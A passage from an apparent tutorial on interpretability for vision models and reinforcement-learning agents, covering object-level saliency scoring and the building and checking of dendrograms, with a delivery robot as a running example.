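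A model can also use the right region to support the wrong conclusion. *Visual Evidence Under Cross-Examination* (2026) gives the example of a boy with a blue umbrella and a woman with a red one. A close view of the woman's umbrella supports the answer "red" if the question is about her, but not if it is about the boy. The paper's benchmark checks whether the effect of such evidence moves to the right answer when the question changes. On a scale where 1 means the full effect moved, a standard way of combining evidence scored 0.512 and the paper's own method scored 0.651. So a robot could box the cyclist, correctly detect that she is moving, and still treat her movement as a reason to expect the pedestrian to step forward.

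*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) reports a human evaluation of a driving model that writes out its reasoning before planning a path. Better reasoning did not consistently go with better paths. The study covers written reasoning as a whole, not just boxes, but boxes written as part of such reasoning could be just as weakly related to the quality of the path.

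## Measuring how much each boxed object affects the agent's choice

A developer can estimate how much a boxed cyclist affects the agent's choice in two ways, since neither the box nor a saliency map provides a score for the whole cyclist. One is pooling, which means adding up or averaging the pixel saliency inside her box. The other is to remove her from the image, rerun the policy and measure how much the output changes.

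### Removing the whole object

Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, made object saliency maps for an agent that plays Ms Pac-Man by removing objects. Their software finds the objects by template matching. It slides a small picture of a ghost or a cherry across the screen and measures how closely the picture matches at each position. This works in a game where objects of the same kind look alike, but pedestrians vary too much, so the delivery robot would need a trained detector.

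For each kind of object, the software uses the matching results to add a layer to the image, with 1 at the object's pixels and 0 everywhere else. The agent's network takes the image and these layers as input and outputs a Q-value, or predicted future reward, for each action.

To score an object, the researchers paint over it with the background colour. If $s$ is the original state, $s_o$ is the state without the object and $a$ is the action the agent chose, the score is

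$$w=Q(s,a)-Q(s_o,a)$$

The map then shades each object according to its $w$. Anyone who repeats this has to remove the object everywhere it appears in the input. This agent receives four frames at a time, so a ghost removed only from the latest frame remains in the other three and may also remain in the added layer.

For $k$ objects, $k+1$ runs of the network are enough, because the original Q-value is the same each time and needs computing only once. Iyer and colleagues give the number as $2k$. The delivery robot's four objects would take five runs, compared with the 256 that Greydanus and colleagues used for a coarse map of an Atari frame.

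### What the sign adds

A positive $w$ means the object raises the predicted reward, as a pellet should, and a negative $w$ means the object lowers it, as a ghost should. Iyer and colleagues call these "good" and "bad" objects. Squared scores don't distinguish between the two. *Explanation of Reinforcement Learning Model in Dynamic Multi-Agent System* (2020) subtracts in the opposite order, so its ghosts have positive scores and its pellets negative ones. A caption therefore has to state the order of subtraction.

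The sign is easy to misread because a "bad" object can be the reason the agent chose its action. Here are illustrative Q-values for the delivery robot.

| Action | Q-value with the pedestrian | Q-value without her | $w$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stop | 4 | 5 | −1 |
| Slow | 2 | 7 | −5 |
| Go | −5 | 9 | −14 |

The robot stops when the pedestrian is there and goes when she isn't. But her $w$ for stopping is −1, so the map would show her as a bad object. Her presence makes every action less rewarding, but it reduces the reward for stopping the least. Comparing the two actions shows how she affects the choice. Her presence shifts the balance in favour of stopping by $w(\text{stop})-w(\text{go})=-1-(-14)=13$.

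### When the mask creates an unnatural scene

Painting over a ghost leaves an ordinary stretch of maze, but painting over a pedestrian leaves a grey shape and her shadow. If the robot also stops for the shape and shadow, her $w$ will be too close to zero, and she will seem not to affect its choice.

One control is to put the same mask on bare paving, as in *See like a Robot*, and check that this changes the Q-values much less than masking the object does.

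*VLA-Trace* (2026) masks whole objects in the camera images of several robot policies. Replacing the entire robot with background reduced the success of one policy, OpenVLA, by 69.42, while masking the target object reduced it by 47.75. The paper concludes that OpenVLA depends critically on seeing the whole robot. That may be right, but some of the drop may come from the strangeness of the image, since a robot's camera would hardly ever show a scene with its own arm missing. The result for another policy, π0.5, is more convincing because hiding the gripper reduced success substantially, while hiding the rest of the robot, which also makes the image look strange, reduced it much less.

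A developer can also change an object instead of erasing it. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) does this in a game with tanks, cities and forts. It turns friends into enemies, big objects into small ones and cities into forts, and changes an object's hit points by 30 per cent. Each change has a meaning in the game, and the results show which of an object's properties the agent is sensitive to, but not what the agent would do if the object were absent. The changes were easy to make because the game stores each property in its own layer of the input. With camera images, a developer would probably need a simulator to make such changes, and the simulator could also delete a pedestrian along with her shadow.

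### Adding up or averaging the saliency in a box

Pooling needs no further runs once the developer has a saliency map, but the ranking of objects can depend on whether she sums or averages the saliency in each box. Suppose the pedestrian's box covers 800 pixels with a total saliency of 400, and the cone's box covers 100 pixels with a total of 90. The pedestrian ranks first by sum, but the cone ranks first by average, with 0.9 per pixel against 0.5.

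| Measure | Pedestrian | Cone | Question it answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sum | 400 | 90 | How much of the map's saliency falls on this object? |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.9 | How concentrated is the saliency on this object? |
| Fall in the probability of stopping when the object is hidden | 0.48 | 0 | How much does stopping depend on this object? |

The last row comes from the earlier example in which blurring the cone swapped the logits for slow and go. Neither the sum nor the average would show that the cone has no effect on stopping.

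Adding up the saliency in each box favours large objects, since even a box on empty paving contains some saliency. If the frame has 6,400 pixels and a total saliency of 1,280, the average is 0.2 per pixel, so an 800-pixel box placed at random would contain about 160. The pedestrian has 2.5 times the saliency expected for her size, and the cone has 4.5 times. Printing the ratio of actual to expected saliency beside the sum would stop a viewer from mistaking size for importance.

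Real measurements show the effect of size. In *On the black-box explainability of object detection models*, Andres, Martinez-Seras and colleagues (2024) made saliency maps for a detector that monitors a person working beside a robot arm. In the maps made with the D-RISE method, the brightest point for the gripper was always inside the gripper's box, but the box held only 1.1 per cent of the saliency. The person's box held 20.4 per cent, although the brightest point was inside it in only 87.5 per cent of cases.

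Which saliency method appears best can also depend on the measure. In a test on videos of hands and objects, *READ* (2026) found that MambaLRP most often put the brightest point inside a labelled box, while the paper's own method put the largest share of positive saliency there.

Box size matters less when a researcher follows one object over time. Atrey and colleagues averaged saliency over a 25 by 15 pixel box around the displayed score in Amidar. The box never changed size, so the sum would have risen and fallen with the average.

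A sum is easiest to interpret when the pixel scores add up to the output, as they do in LRP. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2023) uses this property with a network that predicts a bird's features, then names the species from them. For one bird, white upperparts contributed 6.04 per cent of the relevance and a yellow primary colour 5.83 per cent. Each feature was a single number, so its share didn't need correcting for size, whereas a box's share would. Scores from gradient or blurring maps don't generally add up to the output, so a box with 31 per cent of the saliency can't be said to supply 31 per cent of the agent's reason for stopping.

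Adding up the saliency in a box can also hide an object's effect, because positive and negative values cancel. If a pedestrian's face contributes +50 and her coat −45, the sum is only 5. Showing the positive and negative totals separately avoids this. Boxes also overlap and include background, so saliency from the cyclist's wheel may count towards a pedestrian in front of the cyclist. Using each object's outline instead of a box would reduce this error.

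*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* favors LRP over gradients and blurring partly because LRP puts a high share of its relevance on objects, while the other two put most of their saliency on the background in Pong. This is only weak evidence for LRP, because the comparison assumes that the agents relied on the objects. If an agent used the background, a faithful map would highlight the background too and score badly.

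### Explaining the box itself

A developer may also want to know why the detector drew a box where it did. Suppose the box around the cyclist ends at her waist and leaves out the bicycle. A saliency map for the label "cyclist" may highlight her helmet, but it won't show why the box ends at her waist.

*DExT* (2022) makes a separate map for each part of a detection. It calculates the gradient of the label's logit with respect to the pixels, then does the same for each of the four box coordinates:

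$$G_{\text{label}}=\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x},\qquad G_j=\frac{\partial b_j}{\partial x},\quad j=1,\dots,4$$

Here $x$ is the image, $z_c$ is the logit for label $c$, and $b_j$ is one coordinate of the box. Each detection gets five maps, one for the label and one for each of the four box coordinates. Instead of plain gradients, DExT uses guided backpropagation and integrated gradients, each with and without SmoothGrad. In one detector, the maps for two of the coordinates highlighted the upper and lower halves of the box, but the maps for other detectors did not.

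Testing these maps is harder than testing a classifier's, because removing pixels can make boxes appear or disappear. In one test, DExT follows the same candidate box throughout, even if the detector would no longer display it. In a second, more realistic test, it searches the final boxes for one with the same label and an IoU above 0.9 with the original, and counts the label's probability as zero if there is none.

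For each kind of test, DExT deletes or inserts pixels and tracks seven quantities, including the label's probability, the IoU and the box's width, for a total of 28 measures. For each of the three detectors, guided backpropagation with SmoothGrad ranked first or second overall, and integrated gradients without SmoothGrad ranked last. No method was clearly best at explaining both labels and boxes.

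Fifty-two people also compared pairs of maps. They preferred guided backpropagation with SmoothGrad for two detectors and integrated gradients with SmoothGrad for the third. DExT acknowledges that the maps people prefer may not show what the detector uses. Guided backpropagation also failed the weight test on image classifiers, which is another reason for caution. DExT then compares maps from an untrained and a trained detector of underwater litter. The maps differed considerably for a chain but much less for a small hook.

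Five maps for every object would soon fill a screen, so DExT can reduce each map to a simple shape and draw the shapes for all the objects on one image. Convex polygons received 89 of 156 votes. Another 18 went to "none of the methods", mostly for images with more than nine detections or more than three overlapping ones, which a busy pavement could easily have.

### Explaining a detector from its inputs and outputs

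D-RISE adapts the random masks of RISE to detectors by checking whether the detector still finds the target box when each mask hides part of the image. It compares each new box with the target by multiplying their IoU, the similarity of their label probabilities and the new box's objectness, which is the detector's confidence that the box contains any object. A box with an IoU of 0.8, a label similarity of 0.9 and an objectness of 0.5 scores 0.36. Each mask gets the score of its best box, and pixels visible under high-scoring masks become bright.

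Andres and colleagues left out the label similarity because their detector's standard software reports only the most likely label. Without it, a box in the right place scores equally well even if its label has changed from "cyclist" to "pedestrian".

Comparing positions is essential when several objects look alike. Andres and colleagues compared D-RISE with RISE, which considers only the label, on images of battery kits. The brightest point was on the correct battery in every case with D-RISE and in 1.4 per cent of cases with RISE. The test used only seven images, but the gap clearly arises because a map for the label "battery" is the same for every battery in the picture. A map for "pedestrian" would likewise fail to distinguish between two pedestrians on a pavement.

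Chen, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Object-level Foundation Models via Visual Precision Search*, replace random masks with a search. They divide the image into about 100 irregular regions and add them one at a time, always choosing the region that gives the highest score. Let $m(S)$ be the best product of IoU and confidence when only the regions in $S$ are visible. If $V$ is the whole image, the score is

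$$F(S)=m(S)+1-m(V\setminus S)$$

The score is high if the chosen regions are enough to detect the object and the rest of the image is not. Suppose the detector can recognise the cyclist from either her helmet or her wheel, with $m=0.7$ in each case. The wheel alone scores $0.7+1-0.7=1$, because the helmet is still visible in the rest of the image. The wheel and helmet together score $0.7+1-0=1.7$ if the rest gives no detection. The search therefore finds both, unlike a method that hides one region at a time.

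Chen and colleagues report that their search had an insertion score 23.7 per cent higher than D-RISE's for the detector Grounding DINO on everyday photographs. In *EIVE*, Xiang, Li and Dai (2026) compared the methods on street scenes, where this advantage may not hold. For one detector, the insertion score for the label was 0.171 with D-RISE and 0.087 with the search. Xiang and colleagues used 50 regions instead of 100, which may have been too coarse for small, distant objects.

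Both methods are also slow. In that comparison, D-RISE took 16 seconds per object and the search took 238. Xiang and colleagues' own method took 0.37 seconds and scored 0.235 on insertion, though D-RISE did slightly better on deletion. Their method is fast because it uses attention weights that the detector already computes, so it works only on detectors that compute such weights.

The search can also help explain failures. Our robot's detector found the cyclist with a confidence of only 0.48. If hiding the reflections in the shop window raises that confidence to 0.8, the reflections were probably interfering with the detection. The developer could then add training images of cyclists in front of reflective windows.

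## Building and reading a dendrogram

If a detector gives a cyclist a confidence of only 0.48, it may represent her much like something else on the pavement. A dendrogram can show what that is because it compares many items at once, whereas boxes and saliency maps describe objects in one image at a time.

### What can be clustered

What a tree says about perception depends on the items at its leaves.

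| Items | Distance between two items | What a low join means | Where researchers have tried it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Images or states | Distance between embeddings | The network represents them alike | Classifiers and game-playing agents |
| Class labels | How rarely one label is a runner-up for the other | The network tends to give both labels some probability on the same pictures | Classifiers |
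| Examples of a concept, such as "car" | Difference between the features that separate each example from its background | The network has similar features available for both | Classifiers and detectors |
| Behaviour sequences | Difference between two stretches of play | The agent acted in similar ways | Game-playing agents |

A tree of behaviour sequences is only indirect evidence of what an agent perceives. The delivery robot might slow and stop in the same way for a pedestrian and a dead end. The two runs would then join low in the tree, even if the robot's network represented the two scenes quite differently.

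A policy usually produces one embedding for the whole frame, so a frame that shows the pedestrian, cyclist, cone and sign together doesn't give a separate embedding for each object. To compare them, the developer could collect frames that each contain only one of the four objects and average the embeddings for each object. She also has to choose which layer to take the embeddings from. An early layer may group frames by brightness and a later one by what the robot should do.

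Comparing sequences requires a distance that allows for differences in timing. Suppose one run is go, go, slow, stop and another is go, slow, stop, stop. Comparing them position by position gives two mismatches out of four, although the robot did the same thing and only slowed and stopped one step earlier in the second run. Dynamic time warping lets one step in a sequence match several steps in the other, so the distance between these two runs is zero.

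### The algorithm on four points

The usual method is agglomerative clustering, which starts with every item in a group of its own.

1. Compute the distance between every pair of items.
2. Merge the two closest groups and record the distance between them as the height of the join.
3. Use the linkage rule to compute the distance from the new group to each of the others.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until one group remains.

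With $n$ items there are $n(n-1)/2$ distances and $n-1$ merges. Four items have six distances, but 10,000 images have about 50 million.

Linkage is the rule that defines the distance between two groups. Single linkage uses their nearest members and complete linkage uses their farthest members:

$$d_{\text{single}}(A,B)=\min_{a\in A,\,b\in B}d(a,b),\qquad d_{\text{complete}}(A,B)=\max_{a\in A,\,b\in B}d(a,b)$$

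Suppose the robot's network represents each object by a single number: 0 for the pedestrian, 1 for the cyclist, 2.1 for the cone and 3.3 for the sign. The pedestrian and cyclist are the closest pair, so under either rule they merge first, at a height of 1.0.

Single and complete linkage differ at the second merge. Single linkage uses the cone's distance to the nearest member of the new group, the cyclist, which is 1.1. That is less than the 1.2 between the cone and the sign, so the cone joins the group. Complete linkage uses the distance to the farthest member, the pedestrian, which is 2.1, so the cone pairs with the sign instead.

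| Merge | Single linkage | Complete linkage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | Pedestrian and cyclist, at 1.0 | Pedestrian and cyclist, at 1.0 |
| Second | Cone joins them, at 1.1 | Cone and sign, at 1.2 |
| Third | Sign joins them, at 1.2 | The two pairs, at 3.3 |

Single linkage builds a chain that adds one object at a time, while complete linkage builds two pairs. A developer who had drawn only the complete-linkage tree might report that the robot's network distinguishes people from things, but the single-linkage tree, built from the same four numbers, does not support that conclusion.

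Two other rules are common. Average linkage uses the mean distance between members of the two groups, and here it gives the same pairs as complete linkage, with the last merge at 2.2. Ward linkage merges the groups whose union adds least to the spread within groups. If $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ are the groups' averages, the added spread is

$$\Delta(A,B)=\frac{|A||B|}{|A|+|B|}\lVert\bar a-\bar b\rVert^2$$

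For the four objects, Ward also forms the two pairs, and its three merges have additions of 0.5, 0.72 and 4.84. Software may rescale these before drawing the tree. The Python library SciPy plots the square root of twice the addition, which gives heights of 1.0, 1.2 and 3.11.

To get a fixed set of groups, the developer cuts the tree at a chosen height, and the items that have merged below the cut form the groups. A cut at height 2 gives two groups in the complete-linkage tree and one in the single-linkage tree.

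### Heights and left-to-right order

To compare two items, a viewer follows their branches upwards until they meet. She needs to know the linkage to interpret the height of that join. In the complete-linkage tree, the cyclist and cone are only 1.1 apart but meet at 3.3, which is the distance between the pedestrian and the sign, the two members of the merged group that are farthest apart. In a single-linkage tree, a join at 1.2 means only that a chain of steps, each no longer than 1.2, connects the members, so the two ends of the chain may be far apart.

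A long gap between successive joins, which people often take as a sign of natural groups, can come mostly from the linkage rule. The complete-linkage tree has such a gap, from 1.2 to 3.3, although the four objects are almost evenly spaced, at intervals of 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2.

The order of the leaves means little, except that the members of each branch stay together. The two branches at any join can be swapped without changing the tree, so a tree with $n$ leaves has $2^{n-1}$ possible orders. The robot's four objects have eight possible orders. One is pedestrian, cyclist, sign, cone, which puts the cyclist next to the sign even though the cone is less than half as far from the cyclist as the sign is. A tree with 41 leaves has about 1.1 trillion orders.

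### Checking a tree

Agglomerative clustering returns a tree whether or not the items form groups, so a developer needs to test the tree before she interprets it.

An analyst can check a dendrogram against the distances it was built from. For each pair of items, she takes the original distance and the height at which the pair first joins, called the cophenetic distance, and correlates the two lists. A correlation close to 1 means the tree preserves the pattern of distances well. In the four-object example, the correlation is 0.58 for single linkage and 0.63 for both complete and average linkage. None of these trees is a good summary, because no tree can show that four objects lie at even steps along a line.

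Small changes can also rearrange a tree. If the cyclist moves from 1.0 to 1.1, she becomes closer to the cone than to the pedestrian. Complete linkage then merges the cyclist and cone first, adds the pedestrian at height 2.1 and the sign at 3.3, so the tree no longer contains the original two pairs.

Resampling measures this instability. The developer draws a new set of frames at random from the originals, allowing repeats, recomputes the average embeddings and builds the tree again. After 100 repetitions, she counts how often each group appeared. If the pedestrian and cyclist form a pair in 96 of the trees, the pair probably doesn't depend on a few odd frames. If they form a pair in only 55, she shouldn't base an explanation on that pair. Frames from the same drive are nearly identical, so resampling whole drives is better. She can also repeat the analysis with another linkage and report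 only the groups that appear under both.

A control with shuffled data shows how much structure the method produces from nothing. The developer writes the embeddings as a table, with one row for each item and one column for each number, and shuffles every column separately. Each column keeps its range of values, but the combinations that made some items alike disappear. If the shuffled tree has equally long gaps between joins, the gaps in the real tree are no evidence of groups. (This control needs more than one column, so it wouldn't work on the four-object example.)

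To test a claim that groups match known categories, an analyst should shuffle the category labels. A common score is purity, the share of items that belong to the most common category in their group. Suppose a tree divides 10 frames of pedestrians and 10 of cyclists into five groups of four. With random labels, purity still averages 0.67, because even a random group of four usually has a majority. Smaller groups raise it further, and purity is always 1 for groups of one.

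### A tree of labels from runner-up guesses

A classifier's wrong guesses can show which labels it treats as similar. *Explainable AI Approach using Near Misses Analysis* (Kaufman and Levy, 2025) builds trees from these guesses without examining the network's internals. In one example, a classifier correctly labels a photograph "black swan", and its next two guesses are "American coot" and "goose", which are also water birds.

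For each pair of labels $i$ and $j$, they average the probability that the network gives to $j$ on pictures of $i$, and turn it into a distance:

$$p_{ij}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x\text{ of label }i}P(j\mid x),\qquad w_{ij}=1-p_{ij}$$

Here $N$ is the number of pictures with label $i$. The calculation uses correctly classified pictures and the three most probable labels for each, and it leaves a pair of labels unconnected if their average is below one in a million. The distance between two labels is the length of the shortest path through the network. Suppose the robot's detector assigns "cyclist" an average probability of 0.20 to pictures of pedestrians and "cone" an average of 0.05 to pictures of cyclists, but never confuses pedestrians with cones. The two direct distances are 0.80 and 0.95, so the distance from pedestrian to cone, by way of cyclist, is 1.75.

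Kaufman and Levy then cluster the labels hierarchically but don't name the linkage rule. Their plotted trees join labels at heights of about 15 to 35, although directly connected labels are at most 1 apart under the formula. The plots evidently use a different scale, so the order of the joins is more informative than their heights.

Kaufman and Levy compared four classifiers on 41 labels from the image collection ImageNet, covering animals, vehicles, plants and kitchen utensils. ResNet50 grouped the cats, the dogs, the primates and the vehicles much as a person would. But it joined the water birds first to the fruit and vegetables, then to the kitchen utensils, and only then to the other animals. EfficientNetB0 paired a Persian cat with a kuvasz, a large white dog, and grouped broccoli and cabbage with a wok and a cauldron. Kaufman and Levy attribute the second grouping to a picture of broccoli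 in a wok.

A program turns each tree into sentences. It looks up the labels in WordNet, a database that links words to more general ones, and names each group after the most specific term that covers all its members. A group containing "bed" and "chair" becomes "furniture". The program then follows the path from a label to the top of the tree and writes one sentence for each named group, such as "A chair is part of the concept furniture".

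The names can be less informative than the groups. A single monkey in a group of chairs changes the group's name from "furniture" to "entity". A group of broccoli, oranges, lemons and similar foods was also named "entity", so the software lets a person type in a better name. The sentences may therefore combine the network's groupings with names a person chose.

Kaufman and Levy score a network by the share of general terms in a human classification that also appear in the network's sentences. For example, if the human path for an apple is fruit, then food, but the network's path includes only fruit, the apple scores one half.

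| Network | Parameters | Top-5 accuracy | Score, all labels | Score, animals | Score, vehicles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet50 | 25.6 million | 92.1% | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| VGG16 | 138.4 million | 90.1% | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| EfficientNetB0 | 5.3 million | 93.3% | 0.61 | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| MobileNetV2 | 3.5 million | 90.1% | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

EfficientNetB0 was the most accurate of the four networks but had only the third-best score, so a network can classify well without grouping things as people do. Kaufman and Levy conclude that small, efficient networks form concepts less well, and suggest that altered images might easily fool them. Four networks are too few to establish the first claim, and the researchers didn't test the second. The 41 labels also came from four clearly distinct families that they picked to demonstrate the method.

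The score measures how closely the tree resembles a human classification, not how faithfully it represents the network, so a faithful tree can score low. If a network confuses broccoli with woks, a tree that groups them together is accurate, and a developer would want to know about the confusion.

The sentences also reflect the picture less than they appear to, because the tree is fixed in advance and they depend only on the label the network chose. Two photographs of chairs get identical explanations, even if the network recognised one by its legs and the other by the table beside it.

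### Branches that mix categories

Giving the label "car" a single leaf in a dendrogram assumes that a network represents all cars in much the same way. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade, 2023) tested this assumption on four image classifiers and two detectors by giving each example its own leaf.

Their method needs an image in which someone has outlined the object. It looks for a list of weights $v$ that combines the grids of numbers from a layer's filters into a map matching the outline:

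$$v=\arg\min_v\;\mathcal L\Big(\sum_k v_k f_k(x),\;c\Big)$$

Here $f_k(x)$ is the grid from filter $k$, $c$ is the outlined region and $\mathcal L$ measures the mismatch after the software scales both to the same size. Earlier methods fitted one list of weights to all the cars in a dataset. Fitting a separate list to each image preserves the differences between cars. Mikriukov and colleagues call each of these lists a local concept embedding and cluster them with Ward linkage.

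To choose groups, the program starts at the top of the tree and works down. It keeps a branch if more than 80 per cent of its members share a category, or if it holds less than 5 per cent of the samples, too few to be worth splitting. Otherwise, it splits the branch and repeats the test on each part.

The trees separated animals from vehicles, but many of the smaller branches mixed categories. On photographs from MS COCO, with 19 categories of people, vehicles and animals, average purity over 50 random samples ranged from 0.22 to 0.61, depending on the network and layer. On the simpler PASCAL VOC photographs, it ranged from 0.25 to 0.72. The higher scores on PASCAL VOC may come partly from having more groups, about 24 to 28 compared with 17 to 21, since smaller groups tend to be purer. Purity varied little between samples, with standard deviations of 0.01 to 0.03.

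Purity depended heavily on the choice of layer. In the detector DETR, purity on MS COCO was 0.48 in one of the deeper layers and 0.22 in the last layer tested. The last layer of the classifier SWIN produced the purest groups on both datasets, but it was also the most sensitive to random noise, so clean-looking branches don't guarantee a stable representation. When the researchers added noise with a standard deviation of 10 per cent of the maximum brightness, the new weights had a correlation of only 0.47 with the old ones, compared with 0.58 or more everywhere else.

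Some of the mixing came from the data. Cars, trucks and buses overlapped in all six networks. Inside the mixed branches, the researchers found identical regions that annotators had labelled both "car" and "truck", and a "truck" category broad enough to include vans, pickups and articulated lorries. Correcting the labels would fix the first problem, while the second might need separate categories.

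Single categories also split. Both detectors separated cars into near, middle-distance and far groups, but the classifiers had only the near and middle groups. The researchers think this may be because classifiers train on pictures with one prominent object. They set the height of the cut by hand, so the number of groups is partly their choice. A similar split among cyclists would be worth investigating for our robot, because a network might have good features for a cyclist two metres away but poor ones for a cyclist thirty metres away.

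Each list of weights captures what distinguishes an object from its own background, so two examples can join because their surroundings are alike. For example, people playing tennis, skiing and surfing formed separate small groups. If a robot's cyclists fall into two branches, its developer could mistake a difference in background, such as brick walls versus shop windows, for a difference between kinds of cyclist. The fitting also fails most often on very small objects, which would leave distant cyclists out of the tree.

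Like a probe, this method shows only that information is available in a layer.

### Putting the distances beside the tree

A tree of $n$ items has only $n-1$ heights to represent $n(n-1)/2$ distances, so it has to leave things out. One remedy is to display the distances as well. Here they are for the four illustrative objects:

| | Pedestrian | Cyclist | Cone | Sign |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
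| Pedestrian | 0 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| Cyclist | 1.0 | 0 | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| Cone | 2.1 | 1.1 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Sign | 3.3 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 0 |

The numbers in the table rise steadily away from the diagonal. If the objects formed two pairs, the table would have two blocks of small numbers on the diagonal and large numbers everywhere else. This gives reason to doubt the pairs shown in the complete-linkage tree.

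*HOLE* (Athreya and Rosen, 2025) uses this combination of matrix and tree for hundreds of images, with colours instead of numbers. Its software reorders the rows and columns so that similar items are next to each other, then draws the tree in the same order. This gives the left-to-right order some meaning, because the coloured matrix shows how close any two neighbours are.

HOLE comes from topology, the mathematics of shape. It treats each image's embedding as a point, gradually raises a distance threshold, and connects any two points closer than the threshold. Connected points form a group, and the software records when groups merge. Athreya and Rosen acknowledge that the resulting tree is equivalent to single linkage. It therefore has the same weakness as the chain in the four-object example, where a few images that lie between two classes can join the classes early, even if most of the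 images in one are far from those in the other.

By default, HOLE measures distance by the angle between two embeddings $u$ and $v$:

$$d(u,v)=1-\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

If a brighter street doubled every number in the robot's embedding, the angle-based distance between the old and new embeddings would be zero, but the straight-line distance could be large. Athreya and Rosen prefer the angle-based distance because a network's embeddings carry meaning mainly in their direction, and because straight-line distances between long lists of numbers tend to become nearly equal. Ward linkage needs straight-line distances, so a developer can't choose the distance and the linkage independently.

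Their main experiment used a classifier that labels small photographs in 10 categories with 96.0 per cent accuracy. They took 200 test images, 20 from each category, and built a tree for each layer. Alongside purity they measured homogeneity, which is high when each category stays together in one group:

$$H=\frac{1}{N}\sum_j\max_k|T_j\cap C_k|$$

where $T_j$ is the set of images in category $j$, $C_k$ is group $k$ and $N$ is the number of images. Purity alone would have been useless here. It stayed above 0.95 in every layer, because in the early layers almost every image was in a group of its own. Homogeneity stayed near its minimum of 0.05 through the early and middle layers, then rose to 0.77 in layer 10 and 0.87 in layer 11, while the number of groups fell from about 199 to 33.

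These figures are averages over three samples of images. In a separate check with ten samples, layer 11 had nine or ten sizeable groups every time, close to the true number of categories. But the software chose the height of each cut by maximising a combination of purity and homogeneity, which requires the correct labels. A developer with unlabelled frames from a robot would have to choose the height another way and might get less tidy groups.

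The trees also changed when Athreya and Rosen compressed the classifier by storing its weights as 8-bit integers. Accuracy fell only from 96.0 to 94.0 per cent, but homogeneity in layer 10 fell from 0.71 to 0.61. They argue that measuring accuracy alone can miss such damage. The drop in homogeneity might be an early warning of mistakes on unusual images, or later layers might make it harmless. Testing the compressed classifier on harder images would help to show which.

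### Trees, treemaps and flat maps

The most common alternative to a dendrogram is a flat map, which shows each item as a dot, with similar items close together. Researchers often make these maps with t-SNE, an algorithm designed to keep each item's nearest neighbours nearby. Athreya and Rosen warn that t-SNE involves chance and depends heavily on its settings, so apparent groups may be products of the projection. A dendrogram built from the original embeddings involves no projection, but its linkage rule can also create artificial groups.

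*DendroMap* (Bertucci, Hamid and colleagues, 2022) compared the two directly, using embeddings from image classifiers. It built trees with Ward linkage but drew them as treemaps, in which each branch is a rectangle filled with sample images, and clicking it shows the branches inside. An ordinary dendrogram puts all its leaves on one line, which would make thousands of images too small to recognise.

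Twenty students used both the treemap and a t-SNE map rearranged into a grid. They were not significantly faster with either one on any of seven tasks. When they sorted 40 categories of images into four broad groups, their groups covered 82 per cent of the categories with the treemap and 73 per cent with the grid, but the treemap groups also overlapped more. Neither difference was significant at the 5 per cent level. Fifteen students found a reasonable example of a labelling error with the treemap and 12 with the grid. The students rated the treemap significantly higher for detailed analysis, at 6.05 out of 7 compared with 5.15 for the grid.

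The grid had no hierarchy, so another hierarchical display might have done as well as the treemap. Bertucci and colleagues also measured how well each display preserved the nearest neighbours in the original embeddings. Ordinary t-SNE did best on all 12 datasets, and the tree came second, ahead of the grid. For a developer looking for the frames most like a particular one, a t-SNE map is probably the better choice, and a list of the nearest frames would be better still.

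### Clustering what an agent sees and does

The evidence from agents is thinner, and all of it here comes from games. *IxDRL* (2023), the clearest example of hierarchical clustering applied to an agent's behaviour, recorded an agent playing Breakout and divided the play into traces, each ending when the agent lost a life. It described each trace with several numerical measures of "interestingness", intended to reveal how competent the agent was in different conditions.

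The traces varied greatly in length, so the researchers averaged each measure over the whole trace. They then computed straight-line distances between the averages and clustered the traces with complete linkage. The groups corresponded to different stages of the game. One group contained short, low-scoring traces from early in the game, when the agent still had many lives and was making little progress.

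Averaging makes traces of different lengths comparable, but it discards the order of events. If the delivery robot hesitated early in one run and late in another, the two runs could have the same averages and join at the bottom of the tree.

Dividing play into shorter pieces keeps more of its order. DQNViz is a display for agents that learn to play Atari games. According to *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), users can move from statistics about all of training to single trajectories and then to segments of a trajectory to diagnose the agent's behaviour. Two related systems, DRLViz and DRLIVE, display the internal memory of agents that have one.

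The same paper describes CoreFlow, which shows behaviour as a tree that is not a dendrogram. Its nodes and links show the paths that sequences of events most often take. A fork in such a tree would mean that the robot, after slowing down, sometimes stopped and sometimes went on, whereas a fork in a dendrogram means only that two sets of runs differ.

Other researchers cluster an agent's states instead of its actions. *Graying the black box* (2016) uses a t-SNE map in which each dot is one state of an Atari game. The dots' colours can show the value the network predicts, the action it chose, or facts about the game such as the player's position and remaining lives. Clicking a dot shows the game screen and its saliency map, and buttons step forwards and backwards through the game. A viewer can therefore compare the saliency maps of states that the network represents similarly.

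The researchers identify the groups by eye, with the help of the colours. Where a group has a clear entry and exit, they treat it as a skill and interpret the agent's policy within it. Saulières reports that a related project drew a graph of the transitions between groups of Breakout states on top of such a map. A dendrogram doesn't show these transitions. A graph like this could show that the robot's "cyclist ahead" states usually lead to "waiting" states, even if the two groups are far apart in the tree.

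*Enhancing Interpretability in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Semantic Clustering* (2024) groups states with its own clustering method instead of having people pick out the groups on a map. In a platform game, one group contained states where the agent walked along a ledge and prepared to jump to a higher one. In another group, the agent prepared to jump to a ledge at the same height or lower. The method also separated high jumps where the ledge below stayed in view from those where it had disappeared.

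These groups describe situations, such as being about to jump, rather than kinds of object. That may suit an agent better than a tree of labels, since whether someone is about to cross a robot's path matters more than whether she is a cyclist. But people wrote the descriptions, by looking at the states and an average image for each group. The claim that the agent distinguishes jumps by whether the ledge is visible needs the same kind of test as a claim from a saliency map. A researcher could hide the ledge at the start of a jump and check whether the state changes group and whether the agent then moves differently.

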